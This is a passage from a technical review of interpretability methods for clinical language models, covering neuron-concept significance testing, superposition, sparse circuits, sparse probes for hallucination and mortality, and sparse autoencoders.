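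The neuron is odd even as a malformation neuron, because it is selective mainly through being uninformative about almost every other category. It ranks fifth of 2,304 neurons for malformations (a surprisal of 6.13). Its selectivity implies a total surprisal of about 8.4 over all categories, which leaves only 2.3 for the others, or roughly 0.1 each, where a neuron with random ranks would average 1. For a typical other category, around 90% of the network's neurons are therefore at least as informative as this one.

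This could happen by chance more often than the p-value indicates. The calculation treats a neuron's ranks for different diagnoses as independent, but a neuron that hardly varies between patients will rank low for all of them. If it ranks high for one rare diagnosis, where a few patients can change the estimate, its selectivity will be large. Malformations and transport accidents are probably uncommon among emergency patients in this hospital. Knauer and Rodner list scarce data and the dependence between diagnosis codes among the limits of their test.

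The p-values also depend heavily on the number of diagnoses on the list, C. The published figures fit a C of about 16 to 20 rather than 24, perhaps because some categories were absent from the samples. If C were 24, the formula would give the neuron in the mortality row a p-value of about 0.003 instead of 0.89.

The paper suggests that the mortality result did not reach significance because death depends on many interacting factors, while fixed referral policies have more influence on ICU transfer and admission. That may be true of the outcomes, but the test can't show it because it measured how neurons relate to diagnoses. The samples also differed in size.

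The study therefore doesn't test for outcome neurons in clinical text, because its model takes tables as input and its concepts are diagnoses. Tables can't show how neurons handle negation, copied text or a clinician's choice of words. Testing outcomes instead of diagnoses would be easy, because the formulas work with any yes-or-no label, including death. But a model that has just received the outcomes of hundreds of patients and is predicting that outcome for others must represent the prediction somewhere in its last layers, so finding a neuron there that correlates with death would be unremarkable. The same is true of the last layer of a model trained on notes and then fine-tuned to predict death. Finding such a neuron in the pretrained model, before it had received any outcome labels, would be more interesting.

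### The second version of the search

*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) turned the search into an interactive tool and changed the statistics. Saliency is now the mutual information itself, normalised between 0 and 1, so a neuron can't score well just by outranking other weak neurons. Selectivity is a neuron's saliency for one concept divided by its total saliency for all concepts.

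The tool uses permutation tests instead of a formula to estimate the scores expected by chance. It shuffles the diagnoses between patients, keeping each patient's codes together, and recalculates the scores. Repeating this many times shows what the scores look like when activations and diagnoses have no connection. To correct for the number of pairs, the tool compares each real score with the largest score in each shuffle. The main weakness of the earlier test was its assumption that neurons are independent of each other and that diagnoses are too, which permutation tests don't require.

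The researchers also removed training patients who appeared in the test set and dropped codes with fewer than 100 cases, leaving 354 specific and 282 intermediate codes. They used a newer version of TabPFN with 24 layers and 4,608 neurons. Fewer than 1% of these neurons (at most 46) were significantly salient and selective for a concept.

None of the January paper's winning concepts is on the new Pareto fronts. For the ICU transfer task, the best neurons now track mental and behavioural disorders, particularly depression. For the mortality task, they track cancer, obesity, circulatory disease and disorders of fluid and salt balance. Too much changed between the two studies to tell which change removed malformations and transport accidents. The significant pairs for mortality weaken the suggestion that death is too complex for this kind of search to find any.

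Some of these neurons may mostly copy an input column. TabPFN receives the patient's known illnesses, including a combined column for fluid and electrolyte disorders. Neuron 162 in layer 0 tracks one code in that group (E87, disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance) better than another (E86, volume depletion), with a difference in saliency of 0.12. Knauer and colleagues see this as a sign that the neuron separates conditions that the column combines. They think neuron 145 in layer 22, which tracks circulatory disease, combines related columns, because irregular heart rhythm and high blood pressure are among the four inputs most informative about its activation in patients with that diagnosis. Both interpretations are plausible, but the researchers didn't alter the input columns to check them.

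Both papers report that their search does better than sparse probes, which choose neurons by fitting a classifier. An exhaustive search is almost certain to do at least as well as the probes, because it examines every pair, including those the probes chose, and scores them all on its own two measures.

### Testing thousands of neurons at once

Testing 2,304 neurons against, for example, 1,000 concepts involves about 2.3 million neuron-concept pairs. If no neuron were related to any concept, about 115,000 of these pairs would still pass an uncorrected test at p < 0.05. The 6,947 codes in the January study make 16 million pairs, of which about 800,000 would pass by chance. A Bonferroni correction for 2.3 million tests would require a p-value below about 0.00000002.

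A study of deaths alone would need far fewer tests, but its best neuron could still look impressive by chance. If a neuron has no relation to death, its AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√[(d + s + 1) / (12 × d × s)]

where d is the number of patients who died and s the number who survived. With 50 deaths among 1,000 patients this is 0.042. The highest AUROC in a BERT-sized model full of useless neurons would then be about 0.67 if the neurons were independent. With 1,000 deaths among 20,000 patients it would be about 0.54. An AUROC of 0.65 for the best neuron in the network would therefore mean nothing in the small study and a good deal in the large one.

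Neurons in a real network are correlated, so a permutation test is better here than the formula. Researchers would randomly reassign the deaths among patients and record the highest AUROC of any neuron in the network. They would repeat this perhaps 1,000 times and count how often the highest AUROC from the shuffled data was at least as high as the one from the real data. They would still need to measure the best neuron's AUROC on new patients.

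Large samples create the opposite problem, because almost any feature can pass a significance test. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) tested 479 SAE features from a model that predicts death from intensive-care measurements. Of these, 385 (80%) were significantly associated with mortality: 223 with higher risk and 162 with lower. Chance alone would produce about 24. Most of what staff measure in intensive care has some connection to survival, so a feature built from those measurements will usually have one too. The same is probably true of neurons in a note-trained model, in which case researchers would learn more from the size of an association and from the test of selectivity than from statistical significance.

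### Superposition and neurons with several meanings

A neuron may also respond to things that have nothing to do with the concept under test. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* repeats the well-known example of a neuron in an image model that was active for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

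The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of activations. In the post's example, two neurons represent five concepts. "Dog" is 0.5 on neuron A and 0 on neuron B, "apple" is 1 on A and 0.5 on B, and so on. Concepts that occur together can be confused with another concept. For example, "dog" and "heart" at the same time might look like "apple". The scheme therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. If note-trained models work this way, one would expect shock and kidney failure to share few neurons, since they so often appear in the same note, and shock to share neurons with a concept from an unrelated clinic.

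A neuron like that can still have a respectable AUROC. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 40 die. A neuron is active in all 50 patients with shock, 20 of whom die, and in nobody else. Its AUROC for death is 0.73, and 40% of the patients it is active in die. If it is also active in 200 other patients whose notes mention a dental examination, four of whom die, its AUROC falls only to 0.68. But fewer than 10% of the patients it is active in now die, and four in five of them are the patients with dental examinations. Someone would have to read the notes that activate the neuron to discover this, because the AUROC alone would not show it.

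### Sparse circuits in ordinary neurons

Superposition is the main reason researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. The team searched Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose language model, for circuits, which are small sets of units that are enough to produce a particular behaviour.

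The behaviour was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the measure m is the difference between its scores for the correct and incorrect verbs. For each neuron, the researchers multiplied the change in activation between "The parents" and "The parent" by the gradient of m, which estimates how much the neuron contributes to the choice. They kept the neurons with the highest estimates, set the rest to their average activations, and calculated

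faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. If the full model favours "are" by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.8, and the fully averaged model by 0, faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, setting only the circuit to its average, after which the preference should disappear.

About 200 of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, averaged over four kinds of sentence. Circuits built from SAE features were no sparser. The neuron circuits were this small partly because of an improved method of estimating contributions, but the choice of unit made a bigger difference. Circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the entries of the MLP's output vector. Arora and colleagues suggest that this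 is because the network applies its nonlinear function to each activation separately, which encourages concepts to line up with individual neurons rather than with output entries.

The same explanation may apply to the TabPFN results, because Knauer and Rodner's neurons are entries in the output vectors of layers. If it does, they searched where clean neurons are least likely to be, and a search of TabPFN's MLP activations might find more. This is only a reasonable guess, because TabPFN's architecture and training are very different from Llama's.

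The method would also transfer neatly to Lang1, whose scores for A (no) and B (yes) differ by exactly the log-odds of death:

ln[P(death) / (1 − P(death))] = score of B − score of A

Researchers could use this difference as m and find the neurons that contribute most to it. Real admission notes don't come in matched pairs like "parent" and "parents", but Arora and colleagues report that their findings also hold when they compare each activation with zero instead of using pairs.

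A sparse circuit is still a weaker finding than a neuron with one meaning, because two hundred neurons can together control the choice of verb even if each also has other functions. The set may also not be unique. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) concludes that a small, highly predictive set of neurons may only be a sample from a larger correlated group. Whether a noun is plural is also a much simpler matter than whether a patient is dying.

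### Neurons for people and places

The best evidence for neurons with one meaning comes from well-known names. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for "entity cells", MLP neurons that respond to one person or place, in seven language models. They wrote varied prompts about each of 200 popular entities, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. They then standardised each activation against 399 general prompts and scored each neuron by

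S = (mean activation)² / (standard deviation across the prompts)

A high score means the neuron is strongly active whatever the prompt asks about the entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest results, the top-scoring neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of entities.

The researchers then multiplied the activation of the "Obama" neuron by −3. This cut a normalised measure of the model's recall of facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 entities, suppressing its neuron caused a substantial loss of recall specific to that entity without destabilising the model.

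In the converse experiment, they replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average representation of an entity, and switched on a single neuron. The correct answer was then among the model's five most likely next tokens in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's neuron. The same neuron usually ranked first when they misspelled the name or, in other examples, used an acronym or another language, so it doesn't simply respond to a particular string of letters.

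These results are impressive for single neurons, but the 63.3% comes from favourable conditions. It covers only entities whose neurons had passed the suppression test, and only the 109 questions the model could already answer with the name present. The researchers also tuned the activation strength for each entity. Multiplying by −3 is a harsher intervention than removing a neuron, because it pushes the model away from the entity instead of only removing information. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the models outside the Qwen2.5 family.

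Drugs and diagnoses resemble these entities in some ways. "Norepinephrine", "Levophed" and "norepi" all name the same drug, and a neuron active for all three would be a clinical counterpart of the Obama neuron. Nobody appears to have looked for such a neuron in a model trained on clinical notes, but it is reasonable to expect one. A patient's risk of dying is different because it has no name, so the model has to infer it from blood pressure, age, treatment and other information throughout the note. The evidence from entity cells gives little reason to expect a single neuron that tracks this risk.

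### The audit of Qwen3-32B

In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a pointed V shape found in images of both. Fox faces and V-shaped flames also activate it, and rounded shapes reduce its activation.

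His broader claim rests on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model. The audit counts "poles", each apparently one direction of a neuron's activation, which can be negative or positive in models of this type. He estimates, as quoted on the blog thezvi, that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls the growth of offshoots recursive generalisation. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

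As thezvi points out, the 90% figure isn't directly comparable with an earlier, much lower one. In 2023, at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer comparison. Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, but there is more uncertainty about what counts as one meaning.

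Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raised this objection among others. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. He called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to Hindustan Times, he also worried that understanding part of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron may do something quite different in combination with others. A technical companion paper hasn't been published yet, so outsiders can't check the audit's method for deciding that a pole had a single function.

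Nanda's point about definitions is important for clinical neurons. A neuron might be active on "pressures falling despite fluids", "family meeting today" and "comfort measures only". A generous auditor could say that it detects one thing, that a patient is dying, but that label would not distinguish between severity of illness, the clinicians' expectations and a decision to limit care.

Even if Cammarata is right, his account doesn't predict a neuron for mortality risk. He expects larger models to learn narrower neurons, and he warns that a broad concept such as deception probably breaks down into finer parts that researchers can't identify in advance. Mortality risk looks like another such concept. On his view, a model might have separate neurons for failing kidneys, a family's questions about prognosis and a third drug to support blood pressure, each with some relation to death. It is also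 unclear how far an audit of a 32-billion-parameter model applies to NYUTron, which is about 300 times smaller.

Cammarata's V-shape explanation shows how to test a label. It implies that the neuron should respond to other pointed things and not to rounded ones. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron is active for pool tables but not for a snail's shell or the face of a dobermann. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) includes this kind of check when measuring neurons in models of computer code. To find neurons for a "for" loop, it uses inputs that contain such loops, inputs in which the same token plays another role, and ordinary code, which shows how active each neuron normally is at each kind of position.

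A clinical version for shock could compare a neuron's activity on notes about patients in circulatory shock, notes that use the word in another sense ("shock wave lithotripsy", a treatment for kidney stones, or "shocked at the diagnosis"), and a random sample of notes. The random sample would need separate baselines for vital signs, medication lists and treatment plans, since a neuron may be more active in one section of a note whatever the patient's condition. If the neuron were as active for lithotripsy as for septic shock, it would be responding to the word rather than the condition, even if its activity predicted death well.

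## Small sets of neurons chosen by sparse probes

A small group of neurons might together track a patient's risk of dying even if no single neuron does. One might track falling blood pressure, another failing kidneys and a third a family's questions about prognosis. A classifier that adds up their activations could predict death better than any one of them alone. A sparse probe is a classifier that looks for such a group while using as few neurons as possible.

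No published study appears to have found a small set of neurons that predicts patient outcomes in a model trained on clinical notes. Of the three main studies in this section, two instead look for neurons that predict when a language model will answer wrongly, and the third looks for neurons that predict whether a computer wrote a text. All three test how much a small predictive set reveals about a model, and the same tests would apply to a set that supposedly predicts death.

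### How a sparse probe selects neurons

Let x_i be the pooled activations for patient i, and let y_i be +1 if the patient died and −1 if not. An L1 probe finds the weights w and intercept b that minimise

Σ_i ln[1 + exp(−y_i (w · x_i + b))] + λ Σ_j |w_j|

The first sum is the log loss of a logistic probe. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds λ for every unit of weight. A neuron gets a nonzero weight only if moving that weight away from zero would cut the first sum by more than λ per unit, so most weights end up at exactly zero. The selected neurons are those with nonzero weights. The more common L2 penalty, λ Σ_j w_j², adds almost nothing for a tiny weight, so it shrinks weights without removing neurons.

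Researchers choose λ, the strength of the L1 penalty, and a larger λ makes the probe keep fewer neurons. The number it keeps therefore depends on that choice as well as on the model.

Top-k selection fixes the size of the set, k, in advance. Trying every set is impossible, since 36,864 neurons form about 10^39 different sets of ten. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes several shortcuts. The simplest scores each neuron separately, for example by the difference between its mean activations in the two groups, keeps the k best and fits a new probe to those. This can select redundant neurons. The ten best single neurons might all track shock, while a better set of ten would include some that track kidney failure. Another fits a probe, drops the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeats until k remain.

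Gurnee and colleagues looked for more than 100 properties of text in seven models. They found that early layers represent many properties, such as particular phrases, through combinations of neurons that each have several meanings. Broader properties, such as whether a text is Python code, seemed to have dedicated neurons in the middle layers.

They also point out that the comparison group determines what a probe finds. If researchers compare politicians' names with random words, the probe may find a neuron for people in general. Likewise, if most of the survivors in a hospital dataset came in for day surgery, a probe for death might find neurons that respond to any serious illness. Survivors who were as ill on admission as the patients who died would make a better comparison.

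Repeating the selection for k = 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on gives a curve of AUROC against set size. Each point has to be measured on patients who weren't used for selection or fitting, because chance inflates the AUROC of a chosen set even more than that of a single chosen neuron. In the earlier example of a BERT-sized model whose neurons don't predict death, with 1,000 patients of whom 50 die, a probe that combined the ten best neurons would reach an AUROC of about 0.9 on the patients used to choose them and 0.5 on new patients. Researchers should also split the data by patient rather than by note, so that the same patient doesn't appear in both the training and held-out data.

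### The random-set baseline

If the probe's performance peaks at ten neurons, ten are enough for the probe, but the other neurons may carry the same information. Researchers can check this by comparing the selected set with random sets of the same size.

Suppose every neuron in a layer carries the same weak signal. Its average activation is 0.3 standard deviations higher in patients who die than in survivors, and each neuron's noise is normally distributed and independent of the others. Adding up k neurons multiplies the difference between the groups by k but the noise only by √k, so the two groups are now 0.3√k standard deviations apart. This gives

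AUROC = Φ(0.3√k / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 is there because an AUROC compares two patients, each with their own noise.

| Neurons in the set | AUROC, independent noise | AUROC, noise correlated at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

A researcher who selected ten of these neurons and measured an AUROC of 0.75 might report a sparse set for mortality, although any other ten would have done as well. If instead only ten neurons in a layer of 10,000 carried the signal, a random set of 100 would contain none of them about 90% of the time, and its AUROC would usually be close to 0.5.

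The right-hand column is more realistic, because neurons in a real network share some of their noise. If every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.1, the AUROC never rises above 0.75, however many neurons the probe uses. A curve that levels off early may therefore mean only that the neurons are redundant.

A comparison with random sets also depends on set size. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used an L1 probe to find neurons that predict hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers from a language model. Each set contained at most 0.035% of the model's neurons. On general-knowledge questions, these sets identified false answers with 70% to 84% accuracy in six models, compared with 56% to 68% for random sets of the same size.

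In Llama 3.1 8B, the selected set was about nine neurons out of 459,000. Outperforming nine random neurons shows that the selected ones are better than average, but a few hundred random neurons might have done just as well. On questions about things that don't exist, the selected neurons were less accurate in this model than the random set (43.1% against 50.6%).

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises and to comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons track a general tendency to comply rather than factual error itself. Researchers could similarly misread neurons selected to predict death, which might track something broader, such as how much treatment a patient is getting.

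### Why an L1 probe can choose arbitrarily

If two neurons have identical activations, a probe's prediction depends only on the sum of their weights. If the best sum is 2, the weights can be 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. The L1 penalty is 2λ in all three cases, so the loss is the same. The L2 penalty is 4λ if one neuron has all the weight and 2λ if the weights are equal, so training a probe with an L2 penalty leads to equal weights.

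Real neurons are rarely identical, but when two are similar, small chance differences in the training data can determine which one a probe with a strong L1 penalty keeps. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) notes that the L1 method, also called the lasso, tends to keep one of several highly correlated inputs fairly arbitrarily and may keep a different one if the data changes slightly.

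An L1 probe's choice between correlated neurons could seriously mislead anyone interpreting a mortality set. Suppose one neuron responds to the word "norepinephrine" and another responds to low blood pressure. The two are highly correlated, because patients in shock usually have both in their notes. If the probe keeps the norepinephrine neuron, the model appears to track treatment, and if it keeps the blood-pressure neuron, the model appears to track physiology. A slightly different sample of patients could change which neuron the probe keeps and so reverse the conclusion.

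*Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proposed combining the L1 and L2 penalties, which tends to keep or drop strongly correlated inputs together. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) used this method to find neurons for grammatical properties, on the grounds that neurons work in groups. But the elastic net also pushes the weights of correlated inputs towards each other even when their real effects differ in size or have opposite signs, as *Random lasso* (2011) describes. This might affect neurons for "norepinephrine started" and "norepinephrine weaned off", since many notes contain both phrases but they suggest opposite things about the patient.

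Researchers usually measure the stability of a selection with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated their L1 selections with different random seeds and got an average index of 0.467. Two sets of 50 with that index would share about 32 neurons. They interpret this overlap as a sign of real signal, and it is far above chance, but roughly a third of the neurons in a set still depended on the seed.

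### Hallucination in medical models

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared sets of selected neurons with sets of random neurons, at many set sizes. They studied three language models adapted to medicine (BioMistral-7B, Meditron-7B and PMC-LLaMA-7B) and one general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model answered about 21,000 questions from four datasets. MedMCQA and MedQA contain medical exam questions, and the labelled and artificial parts of PubMedQA contain questions about research papers. The label for each answer was whether it was a hallucination.

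The probes used MLP activations from a single layer, at the point where the model begins its answer. The researchers tested every layer and reported the best. They chose the top-k sets by ranking neurons by their individual AUROC, and separately fitted an L1 probe to all the neurons in the layer. The last column below gives the AUROC of a classifier that uses only the dataset each question came from. It is not in the paper but follows from the published counts.

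| Model | Best AUROC | 500 random neurons | Whole layer | Neurons kept by L1 probe | Dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 3,806 of 14,336 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 1,619 of 11,008 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 1,767 of 11,008 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 3,046 of 14,336 | 0.67 |

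Selected neurons did better than random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50, and there was almost no difference by about 300. Both kinds of set did best at roughly 300 to 750 neurons. Larger sets did worse, probably because a probe with more than 11,000 weights overfits when trained on only about 17,000 questions.

The L1 probes kept between 15% and 27% of the neurons in the layer. Vankadaru and colleagues found that 500 random neurons did about as well as the thousands that the probes kept, which contradicts their description of the number kept as an estimate of how many neurons the task needs.

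The selected neurons also varied a great deal with the ranking measure and the token position. The researchers ranked neurons by a raw value and by an estimate of how much each neuron contributes to the layer's output. The two top-50 lists shared only one to four neurons, although probes based on the two measures had almost the same AUROC. Part of the disagreement may arise because the raw value omits one of the two terms that these models multiply to produce a neuron's activation. The top-50 lists for two different token positions overlapped just as little, with Jaccard indices between 0.004 and 0.032, even though the overall pattern of activation at the two positions was very similar.

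Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that the signal is redundant and spread over many neurons. Judging by the table, differences in the models' error rates between datasets may explain part of this. PMC-LLaMA, for instance, hallucinated on 75% of MedQA questions and 7% of those in the artificial part of PubMedQA. A probe can therefore score well by recognising the type of question, which it could probably do with almost any few hundred neurons. For PMC-LLaMA, predicting hallucinations from the dataset alone gives an AUROC of 0.76, nearly as high as the best probe's. When the researchers trained and tested probes on one dataset at a time, the AUROC for this model fell to 0.60 on MedMCQA and 0.59 on MedQA.

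The evidence for the general Llama model is more convincing. Its single-dataset AUROCs on the same exam questions were 0.86 and 0.79, so its activations carry information about whether an answer is right. But the comparison with random neurons pooled all four datasets and would be worth repeating within each one.

A mortality study could easily run into the same problem. If half of its notes came from intensive care, where 10% of patients die, and half from ordinary wards, where 2% do, a probe that could only tell which notes came from intensive care would have an AUROC of 0.68. Random neurons would probably identify those notes as well as selected ones. Researchers would have to compare selected and random sets within each type of ward and each type of note.

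Vankadaru and colleagues also tried to reduce hallucination by steering, which meant changing activations in the layer where detection worked best. They tested this on the held-out 20% of questions. They tried three targets: the neurons with the largest estimated contributions, the main direction of variation in the activations, and the direction from the average correct answer to the average hallucinated one. The controls were random neurons, unrelated directions and a change of zero strength.

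Steering the selected neurons did not work reliably. Changing them moved the output measure by 0.012, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096. Stronger steering didn't make correct answers more or less likely. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, no comparison between targeted steering and the controls was significant after correction for multiple tests.

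Some of these tests had little chance of finding an effect, because several of the test sets from the artificial part of PubMedQA contained fewer than 50 hallucinated answers. The result is more reliable for the exam questions, where wrong answers were common, although the researchers changed only one layer at a time and kept the answers short. We would also expect this result if the probes mostly recognised question types, because changing how a model represents question type gives it no new medical knowledge.

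### Five checks on a selected set

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* tests whether a sparse set of neurons is the only set that would have worked. It repeats the H-Neurons method on two small models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical version MedGemma 4B, using questions from TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web searches). The researchers had each model answer every question ten times and kept only questions where all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. This gives clean labels but makes the task easier than it would be in use.

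The L1 probes kept only two to nine of 348,160 neurons. In Gemma their AUROC was 0.97 on BioASQ, 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.63 on NQ-Open. The paper then proposes five checks, each of which has a natural counterpart for a set of neurons that predicts death:

| Check | Warning sign | Result | Version for a mortality set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with neurons outside the set | More than 30% of the set have an outside partner with a correlation above 0.7 | 19 of 22 neurons do | Find each neuron's closest partner across patients, swap the two and refit the probe |
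| Stability under resampling | Average Jaccard index below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 | Resample whole patients rather than notes, and select again each time |
| Agreement between L1 and L2 probes | Less than 50% overlap | 0% to 25% | Compare the set with an equal number of neurons that have the largest L2 weights |
| Intervention with a control | No more effect than random neurons from the same layers | Small effects | Compare the change in predicted risk of death after zeroing the set and after zeroing random neurons |
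| Overlap between datasets and models | Jaccard index near zero | 0 to 0.29 between datasets | Select again in another hospital, and again for ICU transfer |

The 22 neurons in the correlation check come from three selections in Gemma. The result supports the view that the L1 probe picked one representative from each of several groups of similar neurons. But a correlation of 0.7 means two neurons share only about half their variance, so a partner may not be an adequate replacement. Swapping neurons for their partners, as suggested in the table for mortality, would test this directly. The paper describes its thresholds as practical guidelines rather than principled limits.

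Comparing L1 and L2 probes adds less to the correlation check than it seems to. An L2 probe spreads weight over groups of correlated neurons, so any set of neurons that fails the correlation check will probably fail this comparison too.

The intervention results are weaker evidence that the neurons affect behaviour than the paper suggests. Zeroing the nine neurons selected for TriviaQA lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, only about one percentage point below the 48.2% measured after zeroing random neurons from the same layers. In MedGemma, zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy on BioASQ from 48.6% to 47.7%, while zeroing random neurons raised it to 50.4%, a larger change. The reported p-values compare zeroing the selected neurons with no intervention, not with zeroing random neurons.

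The direction of the effect is also odd. If the neurons promoted false answers, zeroing them should have made the models more accurate. One possible reason is that the sets included every neuron with a nonzero weight, some of which the probe may have associated with correct answers.

In the last check, the sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, but no neuron appeared in all three sets. The TriviaQA probe still reached an AUROC of 0.87 on BioASQ and 0.72 on NQ-Open, so a probe can work on new data even if repeating the selection on that data would give different neurons. This means a hospital's mortality probe could remain useful in a new setting even if other neurons track risk better there.

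Probes can also fail to transfer. Vaddi and Vaddi tested L1 probes for hallucination in five models on six types of task, including legal questions, financial sentiment and faulty computer code. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a task but 0.563 on the others. A mortality probe might transfer better between hospitals, because two hospitals differ less than these tasks do and because Vaddi and Vaddi counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, including failure to spot a bug.

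### A more stable set in frozen BERT

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, found much more stable sets. They used L1 probes to distinguish human writing from the output of six text generators, with 7,500 texts for each. They did not fine-tune BERT, the architecture behind NYUTron, for this task. Their neurons are the 9,216 entries in the layers' output vectors at the start-of-text marker, rather than MLP activations.

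For each generator, the researchers ran the selection 15 times and kept the neurons that appeared in at least 12 runs, which left 45 to 62 neurons. The average Jaccard index between runs was 0.67 to 0.76, compared with less than 0.01 for random sets. New probes that used only these stable neurons were 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for probes that used all 9,216. The paper doesn't compare this accuracy with that of probes using 50 random neurons, so it doesn't establish that the stable neurons work better than a random set.

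Some of the stability comes from the method. The 15 runs used overlapping parts of the same data, so any two shared at least 75% of their training texts. Bootstrap samples, which the Gemma study used, share only about 63%. Blicharz and Grunwald also picked the penalty and sample size that made the selections most stable, subject to a minimum of 50 neurons. With the same penalty but only 1,000 texts, the Jaccard index was between 0.14 and 0.50. The selection method also mattered, as sets chosen by each neuron's individual AUROC had a Jaccard index of only 0.05 to 0.19 with the L1 sets.

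The effect of sample size matters for outcomes as rare as death. Half of the 7,500 texts were machine-written, so each selection drew on 3,750 positive examples. A hospital where 2% of patients die would need 187,500 admissions to provide as many deaths. The discharge notes in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* cover only about 1,840 deaths. With a similar number of positive examples, the BERT selections had Jaccard indices between 0.53 and 0.68. A set of neurons chosen to predict death would probably be less stable, because death is much harder to predict than whether GPT-4 wrote a text.

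A stable set of neurons can still track superficial features of the text. Among the neurons with the largest weights, the strongest correlations with simple text features were between 0.41 and 0.54, mostly with average word length. These correlations explain at most 29% of the variation in any one neuron's activation, so word length is only part of what these neurons track. Researchers could run the same check on clinical notes, using note length, the number of abbreviations and the hospital's templates.

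Blicharz and Grunwald also replaced the selected activations in a human-written text with those from a machine-written text of the same type (one news article for another, for example). A separate probe that used all 9,216 neurons then gave a different answer in 1.1% to 8.2% of cases, 10 to 16 times as often as with random neurons. Replacing the selected activations with their averages lowered accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points or less for five generators and by 1.06 points for the sixth. Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the signal is redundant, since the remaining neurons carry enough of it to make up for the loss.

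These experiments changed only the activations given to the probe, and BERT never processed the altered values. They therefore show that the probe depends on the selected neurons, but not that BERT uses those neurons for anything. The probe's dependence is unsurprising because a similar probe selected the neurons from the same data. To test whether BERT uses this set, or a mortality set, researchers would have to change the activations inside the model and let the later layers recompute.

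## Learned sparse features in models that read clinical text

Because of superposition, many researchers study the features of sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, instead of neurons. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands.

Several groups have applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to models that read clinical text. Some of the learned features distinguish categories of diagnosis well, and others are associated with diseases that doctors first recorded years later. The main studies in this section didn't test whether features were associated with death in hospital or ICU transfer.

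### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train an SAE once the model itself is finished, using activations from one place in the network, most often the residual stream after a chosen layer. If x is the vector of activations there, the SAE handles it in three steps:

1. The encoder gives every feature in the dictionary a score: u = W_enc x + b_enc.
2. A sparsity rule turns most of the scores into zeros. The result, z, holds the feature activations.
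3. The decoder rebuilds the original vector from the few features that remain: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training adjusts the weights until x̂ is close to x. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, give the classic loss as

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ_j |z_j|

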